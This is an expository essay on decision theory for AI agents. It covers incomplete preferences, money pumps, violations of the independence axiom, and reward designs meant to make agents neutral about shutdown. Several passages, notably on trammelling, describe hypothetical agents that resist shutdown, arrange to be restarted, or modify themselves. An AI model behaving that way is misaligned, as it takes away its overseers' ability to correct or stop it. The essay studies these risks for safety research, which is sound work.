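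### Two people and one pizza

John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued the opposite two months earlier in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Wentworth had once written that incomplete preferences needn't lead to dominated strategies, but Nate Soares persuaded him that they do. In the post's example, the two have to share a pizza and disagree about toppings.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
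| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Someone offers John and David a few chances to trade their pizza for another, and either can veto a trade. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of those. No utility function over toppings fits this pattern, because anchovy would need the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, which would make those two equal. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. They may therefore keep a mushroom pizza when two trades would have gotten them pepperoni, which both prefer.

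Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which John gives up his veto over switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto over switching from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Suppose that half the time they hold a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy, and half the time they hold anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. They have four possible plans.

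| Plan | Possible results | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse both offers | Mushroom or anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both offers | Anchovy or pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only anchovy | Always anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | Mushroom or pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The veto rule amounts to refusing both offers, but each of them does better if they accept both. Under the contract they still get anchovy half the time, but they get pepperoni whenever they would have had mushroom.

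The contract needs an adjustment if one offer is more common. Suppose they hold anchovy three times as often as mushroom. Refusing both offers then gives David 2.5 and John 1.25, while accepting both gives David 2.25 and John 2.5, so David would not sign. They can fix this by randomizing. If they always accept anchovy but accept pepperoni only a third of the time, the probability of anchovy stays at three quarters, and the quarter that was on mushroom moves to pepperoni. David now gets 2.75 and John 1.5, which is more than each gets from refusing both offers.

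Wentworth and Lorell infer that any system with this pattern of gaps has an incentive to complete its preferences. They call the argument intuitive rather than fully rigorous and list several problems with it. For example, the two parties to the contract look ahead when signing it but not when trading, and they must have similar beliefs about which offers are coming.

### The veto rule is only one rule

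The calculation counts against the veto rule, but a pair with incomplete preferences can do better by comparing the four plans before any offers arrive. Both utility functions rank accepting both offers above refusing both, so the pair rules out refusing both. None of the other three plans ranks above another on both functions, so the pair may follow any of them, and it still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

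EJT made this reply in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, using what he called the Caprice Rule. Under this rule, an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one, then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. The rule covers future options as well as those the agent has turned down, which closes the gap in his earlier policy.

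The pair has to settle on a whole plan before it knows which pizza it holds. If it waits and then tosses a coin to decide whether to accept the offer, each response seems reasonable by itself, but the expected utilities are 2.25 for David and 1.75 for John. Accepting the offer in either case would have given each of them 0.25 more. A rule that compares plans prevents this loss only if the agent remembers what it would have done with the other pizza.

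EJT saw a dilemma for the contract argument. An agent that looks ahead can use the Caprice Rule and has no need to complete its preferences. An agent that doesn't look ahead may miss a gain, but it won't know that it missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change. The argument works best when someone with foresight designs an agent without it. Even then, completing the agent's preferences doesn't always help. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, choosing the album leads to an offer of the egg with an extra dollar, so choosing the egg is a mistake. In the other, choosing the egg leads to an offer of the album with an extra dollar, so choosing the album is a mistake. If the designer makes the agent choose the egg with probability *p*, the chance of a mistake is

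0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5

whatever *p* is.

Wentworth replied that an agent can look ahead without knowing which trades it will get. He thought small decision trees misrepresented the world because they implicitly assign most possible trades zero probability. EJT answered that the agent can assign probabilities to later offers and treat each choice as a lottery over where it might lead. Petersen's theorems support this answer, since they allow chance events and trees of any finite size. But they also make it depend on how an agent with preference gaps compares lotteries, which philosophers disagree about.

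### What one run can reveal

Suppose an observer watches the pair follow one of the three undominated plans. A maximizer that gives David's utility a weight of *w* and John's a weight of 1 − *w* would value the plans as follows:

| Plan | Value | Best when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept both | 2 + 0.5*w* | *w* is between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Accept only anchovy | 1 + 2*w* | *w* is above 2/3 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 2.5 − *w* | *w* is below 1/3 |

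Every undominated plan is therefore one that some maximizer would follow. If the pair accepts both offers, an observer can describe it as a maximizer that gives David and John equal weight. Even an observer who sees the pair carry out one plan perfectly, and knows what it would have done with the other pizza, can't tell from this whether its preferences are complete.

The difference is in which plans the pair was permitted to follow, and repeated trials can provide evidence about that. Suppose a tester restarts the agent many times and it sometimes follows each of the three plans. No maximizer with a fixed weighting would do this, because no value of *w* makes all three plans equally good. No other utility function over toppings would explain it either, because all three plans tie only if mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni have the same utility, and the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

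Another test is to add a small bonus to one plan. At *w* = 2/3, a maximizer is indifferent between accepting both offers and accepting only anchovy. If a tester adds 0.1 to both utilities of the anchovy plan, this maximizer always follows it. The agent with gaps may still accept both offers, because utilities of 3.1 and 1.1 remain incomparable with 2.5 and 2. These tests assume that the agent treats each trial as independent of earlier ones and that the tester doesn't redescribe the outcomes afterwards.

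### Trammelling

An agent that starts with incomplete preferences might come to behave, over many choices, as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. For AI safety, EJT hopes to use preferential gaps to build an agent that doesn't try to influence whether someone shuts it down. If trammelling closes these gaps in practice, the agent may start to resist shutdown.

Petersen argues that DSM doesn't cause trammelling in an agent that knows its possible future choices. Petersen and Eric Chen, who wrote the argument together, distinguish between what an agent may do, what it must do and what it actually does. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may walk toward either. Once it is walking toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it prefers hay to water, because it could just as well have walked toward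 the water when it set out.

Wentworth objected that this moves the trammelling to the start. As he understood DSM, the agent picks a plan at the beginning and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. An agent that happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button might then prevent people from pressing it. Petersen agreed that DSM doesn't guarantee a safe response to shutdown, and said that EJT's proposal adds further requirements for that. But Petersen denied that the agent's preferences had become complete, since it might choose differently if it faced the same options again.

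Petersen also described how a complete ranking would make wrong predictions. Suppose an agent never takes the plain egg when it can have the egg with a dollar, but sometimes takes the album instead. An observer could explain this as indifference between the album and the egg with a dollar. But an indifferent agent should always take the album with a dollar over the egg with a dollar, whereas an agent with a gap in its preferences might take either.

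Another participant worried about agents that cross a gap in their preferences to gain something. If an agent can trade the egg for the album and then trade the album for the egg plus a dollar, DSM requires it to give up the egg. An observer who saw only the first trade would see the agent reliably choose the album over the egg. Petersen replied that the agent was still free to end up with either the album or the egg plus a dollar. That answers the worry about final outcomes, but a designer may also care about the route. If the route includes a period when the agent is switched off, the agent might arrange beforehand to be switched back on in better circumstances.

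Trammelling can happen when the agent is unaware of some of its future choices. Suppose it picks the album over the egg, believing that there will be no further choices, and someone then offers it the egg with a dollar less. It always keeps the album, to avoid ending up with something worse than the egg it turned down, even though it has a gap between the album and the new offer. If it had foreseen that offer, it would have ruled out the egg with a dollar less from the start, rather than facing a new decision.

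Suppose an agent's options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two options in different groups. Petersen proves that if there are no chance events, the agent remains free to choose between the best options of the different groups, however many unexpected choices appear. With three groups, there are always at least three such options.

The grouping works only if improving an option can't close a preferential gap. Suppose the agent has a gap between the egg and the album, but would prefer the egg with a million dollars to the album. The agent can compare the egg with a million dollars to both the egg and the album, so all three would have to be in one group, even though it can't compare the egg to the album. Improvements could probably close most everyday preferential gaps. The restriction fits EJT's proposal better, because its agent is meant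 to have no preference between lives of different lengths, however much it could achieve in each.

Petersen did not prove a corresponding limit for unaware agents that also face chance events, or formally describe an agent that follows DSM and meets EJT's other requirements. Wentworth mainly asked whether a capable agent's choices would keep revealing the gaps that matter for shutdown. The theorems are encouraging on this point, but they don't settle it for the full design.

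### Gambles between things the agent cannot compare

Chance makes incomplete preferences harder to defend. Suppose an agent can choose between two gambles on a fair coin:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Egg | Album |
| With a bonus | Album with a dollar | Egg with a dollar |

Philosophers call this opaque sweetening. The bonus gamble seems clearly better because it gives the same chances of an egg and an album, plus a dollar either way. But however the coin lands, one gamble yields an egg and the other an album, and the agent has no preference between them because it can't compare the two, even when one comes with a dollar.

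In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) imagine someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and a poet, which is more fulfilling. The plain gamble is lawyer on heads and poet on tails, and the bonus gamble is the reverse with a dollar more in salary. Francis and Gustafsson argue that the agent should prefer the bonus gamble because it offers more money on average and equal prospects of fulfilment. Bader had reached the same conclusion in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017).

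Some philosophers reply that it is fine to have no preference now if you know you will have none once the coin has landed. Francis and Gustafsson point out that this principle doesn't hold in general. Suppose one ticket adds sugar to your coffee on heads and another adds it on tails. You know that after the toss you won't be indifferent between the tickets, but you should be indifferent now.

An agent with a set of utility functions reaches the same verdict as Francis and Gustafsson if it compares gambles by their expected values. Each function gives the bonus gamble a higher expected value, so the agent prefers it. But comparing gambles this way conflicts with another plausible principle, which Lederman (2023) calls Negative Dominance in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Under this principle, an agent that prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one possible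 outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second.

Lederman's example is a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate for exchanging them. The consumer has no preference between keeping their current fruit and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping it and trading two apples for four oranges. If a coin toss decides which trade happens, the consumer gains one apple and one orange on average. The coin toss seems worth taking, even though the consumer prefers neither trade to keeping their current fruit.

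Lederman proves that the conflict arises even if the consumer judges gambles by their average only when a single fruit is at stake:

1. The consumer is indifferent between doing nothing and a coin toss to gain or lose four apples, and likewise for oranges. By independence, they are also indifferent between doing nothing and a gamble with four equally likely results: gain four apples, lose four apples, gain four oranges, or lose four oranges.
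2. Add four oranges to the result that loses four apples, and four apples to the result that loses four oranges. The consumer now prefers the gamble to doing nothing.
3. Two of the results now gain four oranges and lose either no apples or four, which is an average loss of two apples. The other two gain four apples and lose two oranges on average.
4. By independence, the consumer prefers a coin toss between these two averages to doing nothing. The averages are the two trades they didn't prefer to doing nothing, so Negative Dominance fails.

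So an agent with gaps like these has to give up Negative Dominance, independence or one of the proof's other assumptions. Lederman develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence. Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. They describe someone who prefers a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of vacation to an even gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages only $150,000 and 30 days, so the preference makes sense even if the person can't rank the first job against either of the others. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears agree that rejecting Negative Dominance is the most natural response for people who accept incomparability. But this rules out deferentialism, a position that several of those people have defended.

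An agent that satisfies Negative Dominance can also miss out on gains if it considers each gamble by itself. Suppose someone offers the consumer the apple and orange gamble a hundred times, with independent coin tosses. Accepting every time has about a 99.9% probability of leaving them with more apples and more oranges than refusing every time. The consumer can prefer accepting all hundred without violating Negative Dominance, because many of the combined results are better than refusing. As with the pizzas, the agent does better by comparing whole plans.

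If an agent gives up Negative Dominance, randomizing between two permissible plans can be impermissible. In the pizza case, the agent is permitted to accept only anchovy or only pepperoni. But tossing a coin between these plans has expected utilities of 2.25 for David and 1.75 for John, and accepting both offers is better for each of them. The agent can avoid this gamble by treating the coin toss as a plan and ruling it out, but then it can't always randomize between permissible plans. That matters for any design in which the agent is supposed to choose at random when it has no preference.

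### Whether anyone would build or keep such an agent

Proving that agents with incomplete preferences are possible does not settle whether capable agents will maximize expected utility, because other designs may be easier to make or more useful.

One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* argued that an agent with incomplete preferences needs only a fairly simple tie-breaking function to make them complete. Its preferences will stay incomplete only if its makers leave that function out and the agent never acquires one by changing itself or by gradual drift. A commenter on Petersen's post asked why anyone would want incompleteness if an agent with complete preferences could have made the same decisions.

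This objection is strong if we only want good performance in the pizza game. A maximizer that gives David and John equal weight accepts both offers and never has to work out which plans are permissible. The objection is less convincing if we want the gap itself. No maximizer would prefer the egg with a dollar to the plain egg and still be willing to choose either way between the album and the plain egg, and between the album and the egg with a dollar. EJT wants the agent to behave like this toward shutdown, so a simpler agent without the gap wouldn't meet his goal.

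Even if someone builds an agent with gaps in its preferences, it may not keep them. Filling a gap never requires the agent to act against its current preferences, so it has no reason to object. EJT acknowledged in the comments that this indifference to completing its preferences "remains an issue". Wentworth noticed that in all of EJT's examples the agent was indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them. A designer who relies on the gaps would therefore need some other way to protect them. But indifference doesn't push the agent to fill the gaps either. Whether it fills them would depend on how it learns and what else in its environment favors doing so.

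The agent may also be less useful to its owner. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) considers agents that have no preference between histories of different lengths. Other researchers have trained such agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. In one example, a history lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to get more time to collect coins. An agent with no preference between the two lengths collects as many coins as it can in the time it has, but it chooses the length at random. Even if a thousand coins are within reach only in the long history, it presses the button only half the time. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax and notes that it can be as large as we like. The agent's strategy isn't dominated, because the agent doesn't prefer the long history with a thousand coins to the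 short one with few, but an owner who wants coins would do better with a maximizer.

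## Constructed agents that violate independence

An agent with preferential gaps can avoid sure losses without ever acting against a strict preference. This is harder for an agent that violates independence, because in some decision trees the plan it likes best at the start includes a later choice that it will not want to make when the time comes.

### The plan and the later choice

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes an urn that Howard Raiffa used in 1968 to turn the Allais paradox into a two-stage decision. The urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and someone draws one. In the version used here, the agent gets nothing if the ball is orange. If it is white, the agent chooses between a safe prize of $1 million and a risky prize, a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing.

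Suppose the agent would take the safe prize if offered a direct choice between the two. Before the draw, though, planning to take the safe prize gives it an 11% chance of $1 million, while planning to take the risky prize gives it a 10% chance of $5 million (0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10). Like most people, the agent prefers the 10% chance of $5 million.

These preferences violate independence, because adding the same 89% chance of nothing to both prizes reverses the agent's ranking. No utility function over money fits them, as in Yudkowsky's version of the Allais paradox.

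At 8:55 the agent plans to take the risky prize if the ball is white. The ball turns out to be white at 9:00, but when the agent must choose at 9:05, it prefers the million. Its tastes haven't changed, and its plan already allowed for everything it has learned.

Raising the payment for an orange ball to $1 million doesn't remove the problem for people with Allais's original preferences. They would plan to take the safe prize if orange pays $1 million and the risky prize if it pays nothing. But whichever prize they prefer outright, they will want to abandon their plan in one of the two decision trees.

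### Turning the conflict into a payment

Gustafsson uses this conflict to build a money pump for independence. Suppose the agent already owns a ticket for the risky prize, which counts only if the ball is white. It knows that a seller will make two offers:

1. Before the draw, the agent can pay $1,000, whatever the ball's color, for the seller to go away.
2. If it doesn't pay and the ball is white, it can swap the risky prize for the safe one for free.

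The agent would accept the swap, so refusing to pay leaves it with an 11% chance of $1 million, while paying leaves it with a 10% chance of $5 million, less the $1,000 payment. If $1,000 is too little to change its preference, it pays. It could have kept both the ticket and the money by refusing both offers, so it is $1,000 worse off whichever ball comes out.

This agent is sophisticated, meaning that it predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan it will actually follow. A naive agent picks whichever plan looks best at each point, without considering whether it will follow through. The naive agent refuses to pay the $1,000 because it expects to keep the risky prize, but then it swaps. It ends up with the chances it liked less at the start, but it doesn't take a sure loss.

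*On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay defending agents that violate independence, describes a different money pump that does exploit the naive agent. The agent starts with a ticket for the safe prize and pays $1,000 to swap it for the risky ticket. If the ball is white, it pays another $1,000 to swap back and ends up with $998,000 instead of $1 million. If the ball is orange, it has lost $1,000 on a ticket that pays nothing.

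| How the agent chooses | Starts with the risky ticket; the seller asks $1,000 to go away | Starts with the safe ticket; each swap costs $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | Refuses to pay, then swaps if the ball is white | Loses $1,000 on orange and $2,000 on white |
| Sophisticated | Loses $1,000 | Refuses the first swap and loses nothing |
| Resolute | Keeps the risky ticket for free | Buys the risky ticket for $1,000 and keeps it |

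The essay originally called sophisticated agents immune to money pumps. EJT pointed out in the comments that these agents can end up paying for something they could have kept for free, and the essay's author added a correction.

Gustafsson's pump works directly only against an outright reversal. Suppose instead that the agent prefers the safe prize to the risky one but is indifferent between the two tickets. Gustafsson makes the safe prize slightly worse, but still preferable to the risky one. The ticket for this worse prize should be less attractive than the original safe ticket, and so less attractive than the risky ticket. This is an outright reversal, so the pump applies, provided that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

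### Why carrying out the plan is enough

A resolute agent avoids the loss in both pumps because it ranks whole plans before the draw and carries out the one it ranks highest. If it always ranks a plan below any other that pays more whichever ball is drawn, it will never follow a plan that is sure to leave it with less than another available plan.

This reasoning doesn't use independence. The resolute agent still prefers the safe prize outright and the risky ticket before the draw, so it has no expected utility representation over amounts of money. If it can carry out its plans, it is a second kind of counterexample to the universal version of the claim, alongside agents that follow DSM. Unlike a DSM agent, which never has to turn down something it strictly prefers, this one must turn down a million dollars at 9:05.

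### Hammond's derivation

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from requirements on how an agent behaves in decision trees, without mentioning a seller. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) includes a plain-language summary of the argument, written by the AI model Claude, which Hammond called very good. Hammond considers a rule that names at least one acceptable option at every choice point of every finite tree. He requires the rule to lead to the same consequences in any two trees that offer the same possible consequences, even if the trees have different shapes. He also requires that, at any choice point, the rule recommend what it would recommend if the decision began there, regardless of what came before.

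In the urn case, if the past doesn't matter, the agent must take the million after a white ball, as it would if offered the choice outright. If the tree's shape doesn't matter either, it must also choose the safe ticket before the draw, because the same chances are available whether it chooses before or after. The same reasoning applies to any prizes, any probability and any payment for an orange ball, so the agent must satisfy independence. If it must also satisfy a continuity requirement, it must maximize expected utility.

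Hammond calls the requirement about the tree's shape "consequentialism" and the one about the past "consistency", but many later writers use "consequentialism" for the requirement about the past.

Hammond's theorem also yields completeness and transitivity, so it would exclude the agents with preferential gaps too. It doesn't apply to them because their choices depend on the past. For example, a DSM agent keeps the album because it gave up the egg. Hammond later derived completeness, transitivity and independence from a different starting point, the avoidance of predictably regrettable consequences.

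### Risk that the agent has already run

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that for an agent that violates independence, a risk it has already run is gone "in the sense of having been consumed" but still relevant to its choices. After surviving an 89% chance of winning nothing, Machina's agent still includes that chance when it compares its options, so it continues to compare a 10% chance of $5 million with an 11% chance of $1 million. Because these are the same two gambles it compared before the draw, it doesn't change its mind.

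A parent with one car and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the car to either child outright. Suppose the coin picks the daughter. If only the remaining options mattered, the parent would want to toss again, and would want the same after every result. Most parents would think one toss was enough.

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen defended resolute choice, in which the agent's evaluation at the start settles what it does later. Lotito treats McClennen's model and Machina's as substantially equivalent, and both lead to the same choice in the urn case. But at 9:05 McClennen's agent holds to its resolve although it would otherwise prefer the million, whereas Machina's agent, which still counts the risk it has run, prefers the risky prize.

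In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Thoma (2018) argues that Hammond's argument relies on two conflicting ideas of what the agent wants, neither of which supports both of his requirements. If the agent wants, at each moment, the best of the gambles still open to it, then it should take the million at 9:05, and abandoning its earlier plan is not a failure. If it still wants the best of the gambles that were open at 8:55, then it should keep the risky prize, and it has no reason to ignore the past.

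Thoma considers the sure loss of $1,000 a better objection, at least for an agent that ultimately cares only about outcomes. But such an agent can keep its attitude to risk and avoid the loss by changing its later choices. If the agent also cares about gambles for their own sake, the sure loss may not count against it. Someone who badly wants certainty, for example, might prefer a guaranteed small prize to a gamble that pays more in every case.

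### Theories that use this opening

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows a rational agent to give extra weight to worse outcomes. For a gamble that yields either one prize or nothing, with the utility of nothing set at zero, its value is

r(*p*) × U(prize)

where *p* is the chance of the prize and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility.

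Suppose instead that r(*p*) = *p*/(2 − *p*), and that $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.15. The agent then has the preferences in the urn case:

| Choice | Value of the safe option | Value of the risky option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prizes outright | 1 | 0.833 × 1.15 = 0.958 |
| Tickets before the draw | 0.0582 | 0.0526 × 1.15 = 0.0605 |

Buchak's theory never ranks an option above one that is better in every state of the world. A resolute agent that uses it to rank whole plans will therefore never choose a plan that is sure to leave it worse off than another available plan.

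Maximin rules are for agents that don't know the probabilities. The agent considers a set of probability functions and judges each option by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it. Daniel Ellsberg's example uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. A bet on red has a 1/3 chance of winning, but the chance for black could be zero, so a maximin agent bets on red. If both bets also win on yellow, the agent prefers the bet on black, because black and yellow together have a chance of exactly 2/3.

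Now suppose the agent wins $100 if the ball is yellow and otherwise gets to bet on red or black. It plans to bet on black, which gives it a 2/3 chance of winning overall. But once it hears that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red lies somewhere between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. The agent now prefers red, and a seller can exploit this in the same way as in the Allais case.

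A maximin agent also has to consider related offers together. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What were you thinking?*, imagine a fund manager who is unsure about the long-run effects of global warming. Suppose one asset pays 1 if the effects are severe and nothing if they are mild, and another does the opposite. If the manager thinks the chance of severe effects is between 0.4 and 0.6, each asset is worth 0.4 by the maximin rule. If a seller offers them one after the other at 0.45 each, a manager who judges each offer by itself refuses both. A manager who compares whole plans would buy both, because together they cost 0.9 and pay 1 whatever happens.

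Some maximin agents face no conflict between their plans and their later preferences. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) discuss Epstein and Schneider's rectangularity condition, which lets a maximin agent ignore the past and still keep to its plans. The condition ties the agent's set of probabilities to the order in which information arrives. This doesn't contradict Hammond's theorem, which requires a decision rule to work in every possible tree.

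Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, reached a similar position from updateless decision theory. In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, Garrabrant wrote that every argument for utility assumes that an agent who observes something stops caring about the possible worlds where the observation went differently. An updateless agent still cares about those worlds. It chooses a policy in advance for everything it might observe, and judges the policy by how it does across all the possible worlds.

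Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, they give an agent $1 million if they predicted that the agent would hand over $50 on tails. If the coin lands tails, an updateless agent pays the $50, because with a reliable predictor the policy of paying is worth an average of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $50 = $499,975. This calculation is an expected value, so an updateless agent can still be a maximizer. Garrabrant argues that it doesn't have to be, because the usual argument for independence requires the agent to forget the branch that didn't happen.

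*On The Independence Axiom* proposes another example, an agent that maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth. A commenter replied that this agent in effect maximizes the expected logarithm of its final wealth. Its bets vary with circumstances only because the same bet can lead to different final wealth. The commenter seems to be right, in which case the agent satisfies independence. The agent sticks to its plans, but so does any expected utility maximizer with stable preferences.

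### A maximizer after all?

EJT defends independence against the Allais paradox by appealing to disappointment. If getting nothing feels worse when a win was nearly certain than when it was a long shot, these are different outcomes, and an expected utility maximizer can treat them differently. The essay's objection is that independence becomes unfalsifiable if we may always add a feeling to the outcome.

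This explanation can be tested, however. One commenter suggested letting people choose on behalf of a charity when they will never learn the result. If they still show the Allais pattern, disappointment can't be the reason. EJT knew of no such study. Raiffa's urn is another test. An agent that wants to avoid disappointment knows it will be disappointed if it sees a white ball, takes the risky prize and loses, so it would plan to take the million. A resolute agent with Allais preferences plans to take the risky prize and then takes it.

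A more general redescription, which gives every outcome the value of the whole gamble it came from, can't fail. In the example with Buchak's theory, each result of the risky ticket then has a utility of 0.0605, and each result of the safe ticket 0.0582. The agent maximizes expected utility, but only because winning $5 million and winning nothing count as equally good if they come from the same ticket. This utility function just repeats the agent's ranking of gambles, so it can't be used to predict how the agent will rank a new one.

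A defender of the resolute agent can't describe the outcomes more finely either. If they say the agent values the risky prize more when it has planned to take it, they may have given the agent a utility function, as with the fruit swapper who wanted the round trip.

### Whether the resolve lasts

In Hammond's 1976 example, someone is considering whether to take an addictive drug. They would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop, but they know that once they start they will want to continue. A naive person starts and becomes addicted, a sophisticated person never starts, and a resolute person starts and then stops as planned. Many people have made that plan, and whether it works depends on the person.

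Gustafsson considers it irrational to act against one's own preference, as McClennen's agent does at 9:05, and changing the preference instead would concede his point. Machina's agent seems to avoid both problems, since it compares the same gambles throughout, but Gustafsson would ask why it still cares about a risk that is over. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because its standards apply to each action locally. Capable machines could still be resolute, even if rationality doesn't require it.

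A machine that could modify itself would have different incentives before and after the draw. Beforehand, a sophisticated agent is willing to pay $1,000 to make sure it keeps the risky prize, so it would also be willing to make itself resolute. It could get the same result by changing its preferences so that it always favored the risky prize. But then it would also take the risky prize in an outright choice, which it doesn't currently want, so by its own standards becoming resolute is better. After a white ball, however, an agent that ignores the past would rather stop being resolute and take the million. Resoluteness is therefore more likely to last if the agent adopts it early and can't easily undo it.

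Gustafsson points out that binding oneself is an extra option, which belongs in the decision tree and might carry a penalty. If the penalty is large enough, the agent won't bind itself, and the original money pump works again. This objection applies to a sophisticated agent that wants to become resolute, but not to one that its designer made resolute from the beginning.

A resolute agent also depends on remembering which risks it has already run. If someone restarts it at 9:05 without any record of the draw, it sees only a choice between the two prizes and takes the million. Its designer has to decide how far back those risks should count.

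### What a designer would have to demonstrate

A designer who claims this escape would first have to fix the outcomes, for example as amounts of money, and show that the agent really violates independence. In repeated trials, the agent could take the safe prize outright, choose the risky ticket before the draw, and keep the risky prize after a white ball. An agent with strict preferences that maximizes the expected utility of money can't do all three, because it would favor the same prize each time. A naive agent would switch prizes after the white ball. A sophisticated agent would too, unless it had paid to prevent the offer, so the trials should also show the resolute agent refusing to pay.

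The designer would then need an argument that, even in decision trees nobody has tested, the agent treats related offers as parts of one plan and never prefers a plan that is worse in every case. A plan made at 8:55 may not cover unexpected offers. Machina's approach lets the agent evaluate them if it remembers the earlier risks. The agent would also have to stick to its plan when the stakes are high and when it can change its own code.

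Planning this way can take a lot of computation. Suppose chance determines which one of ten choice points an agent reaches, and the agent has two options at each. An expected utility maximizer can settle each choice separately, which takes ten comparisons. An agent that violates independence may have to compare all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans, because the best choice at one point can depend on what it would do at the others. A designer would have to find a shortcut that doesn't make the agent satisfy independence again.

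An agent successfully designed to violate independence might still look like an expected utility maximizer most of the time. In 2009 Stuart Armstrong argued that if an agent faces many independent gambles whose results add up, and none of them varies too widely, it will choose mostly by average result even if it violates the independence axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that wealth often compounds instead of adding up. But an agent that maximizes its expected growth rate is still maximizing expected utility, with utility equal to the logarithm of wealth. The clearest departures from expected utility would therefore come in large, rare gambles, which are the hardest to test repeatedly.

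## Training agents to have incomplete preferences

Petersen specified an agent with preferential gaps and proved theorems about it. Developers of modern AI systems can't specify preferences this directly. They train a system by rewarding some behavior and find out afterwards what it has learned. Elliott Thornley, who writes as EJT, has worked with various co-authors on a reward meant to produce preferential gaps, first in very simple agents and more recently in language models.

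The missing preferences concern when the agent gets shut down. A trajectory is everything that happens from the start of a run until shutdown. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. It might prefer a long run with three coins to a long run with two, but have no preference between either long run and a short run with one coin. No utility function over trajectories can represent these preferences, for the same reason that none can in the example of the egg and the album.

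### A reward for varying the length

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reports the first experiments. The agents collect coins in a small grid. In the main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button by moving onto it. The agent can get a coin worth 3 if it presses the button, and at best a coin worth 2 if it doesn't.

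An ordinary reward pays the agent the value of each coin, so the agent learns to press the button nearly every time. The new reward, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), pays less for a length that the agent has already chosen often. The agent plays the same grid 64 times in a row, and a coin of value *c* collected on run *i* earns

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m

where N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most the agent could have collected at that length, and λ is a constant, here 0.9. Suppose the agent's first two runs were long. On the third run, the best coin earns 0.9^(2−1) = 0.9 if the run is long and 0.9^(0−1) = 1.11 if it is short.

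These agents can't tell one run from another, so they can't alternate between lengths as an agent that remembered its earlier runs could. The best they can do is choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible in the time available. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected reward over a series does this and chooses each length with equal probability.

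They use two scores. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how evenly it spreads its choices over the lengths:

neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

When an agent can choose between two lengths, its neutrality is 1 if it chooses each equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Ten agents trained with the ordinary reward averaged 0.94 on usefulness and 0.20 on neutrality. Ten DReST agents averaged 0.90 on usefulness and 0.99 on neutrality.

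An agent can get the maximum usefulness score without collecting the most value. For example, a DReST agent that collects 2 on short runs and 3 on long ones gets the maximum score but averages only 2.5, while an agent that always presses the button gets 3. Thornley and colleagues call the "shutdownability tax" small because DReST agents don't need many more training runs to become useful. Thorstad's safety tax is the value lost by choosing short runs, so both claims can be true.

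In realistic tasks, designers may not know the m in the formula, so the researchers tried leaving it out in a grid where one coin was worth more than the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. That is a weak standard, since an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time still scores about 0.5. But Thornley and colleagues' argument that such agents will tolerate shutdown requires only that the choice be fairly random, not evenly split.

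### New gridworlds and language models

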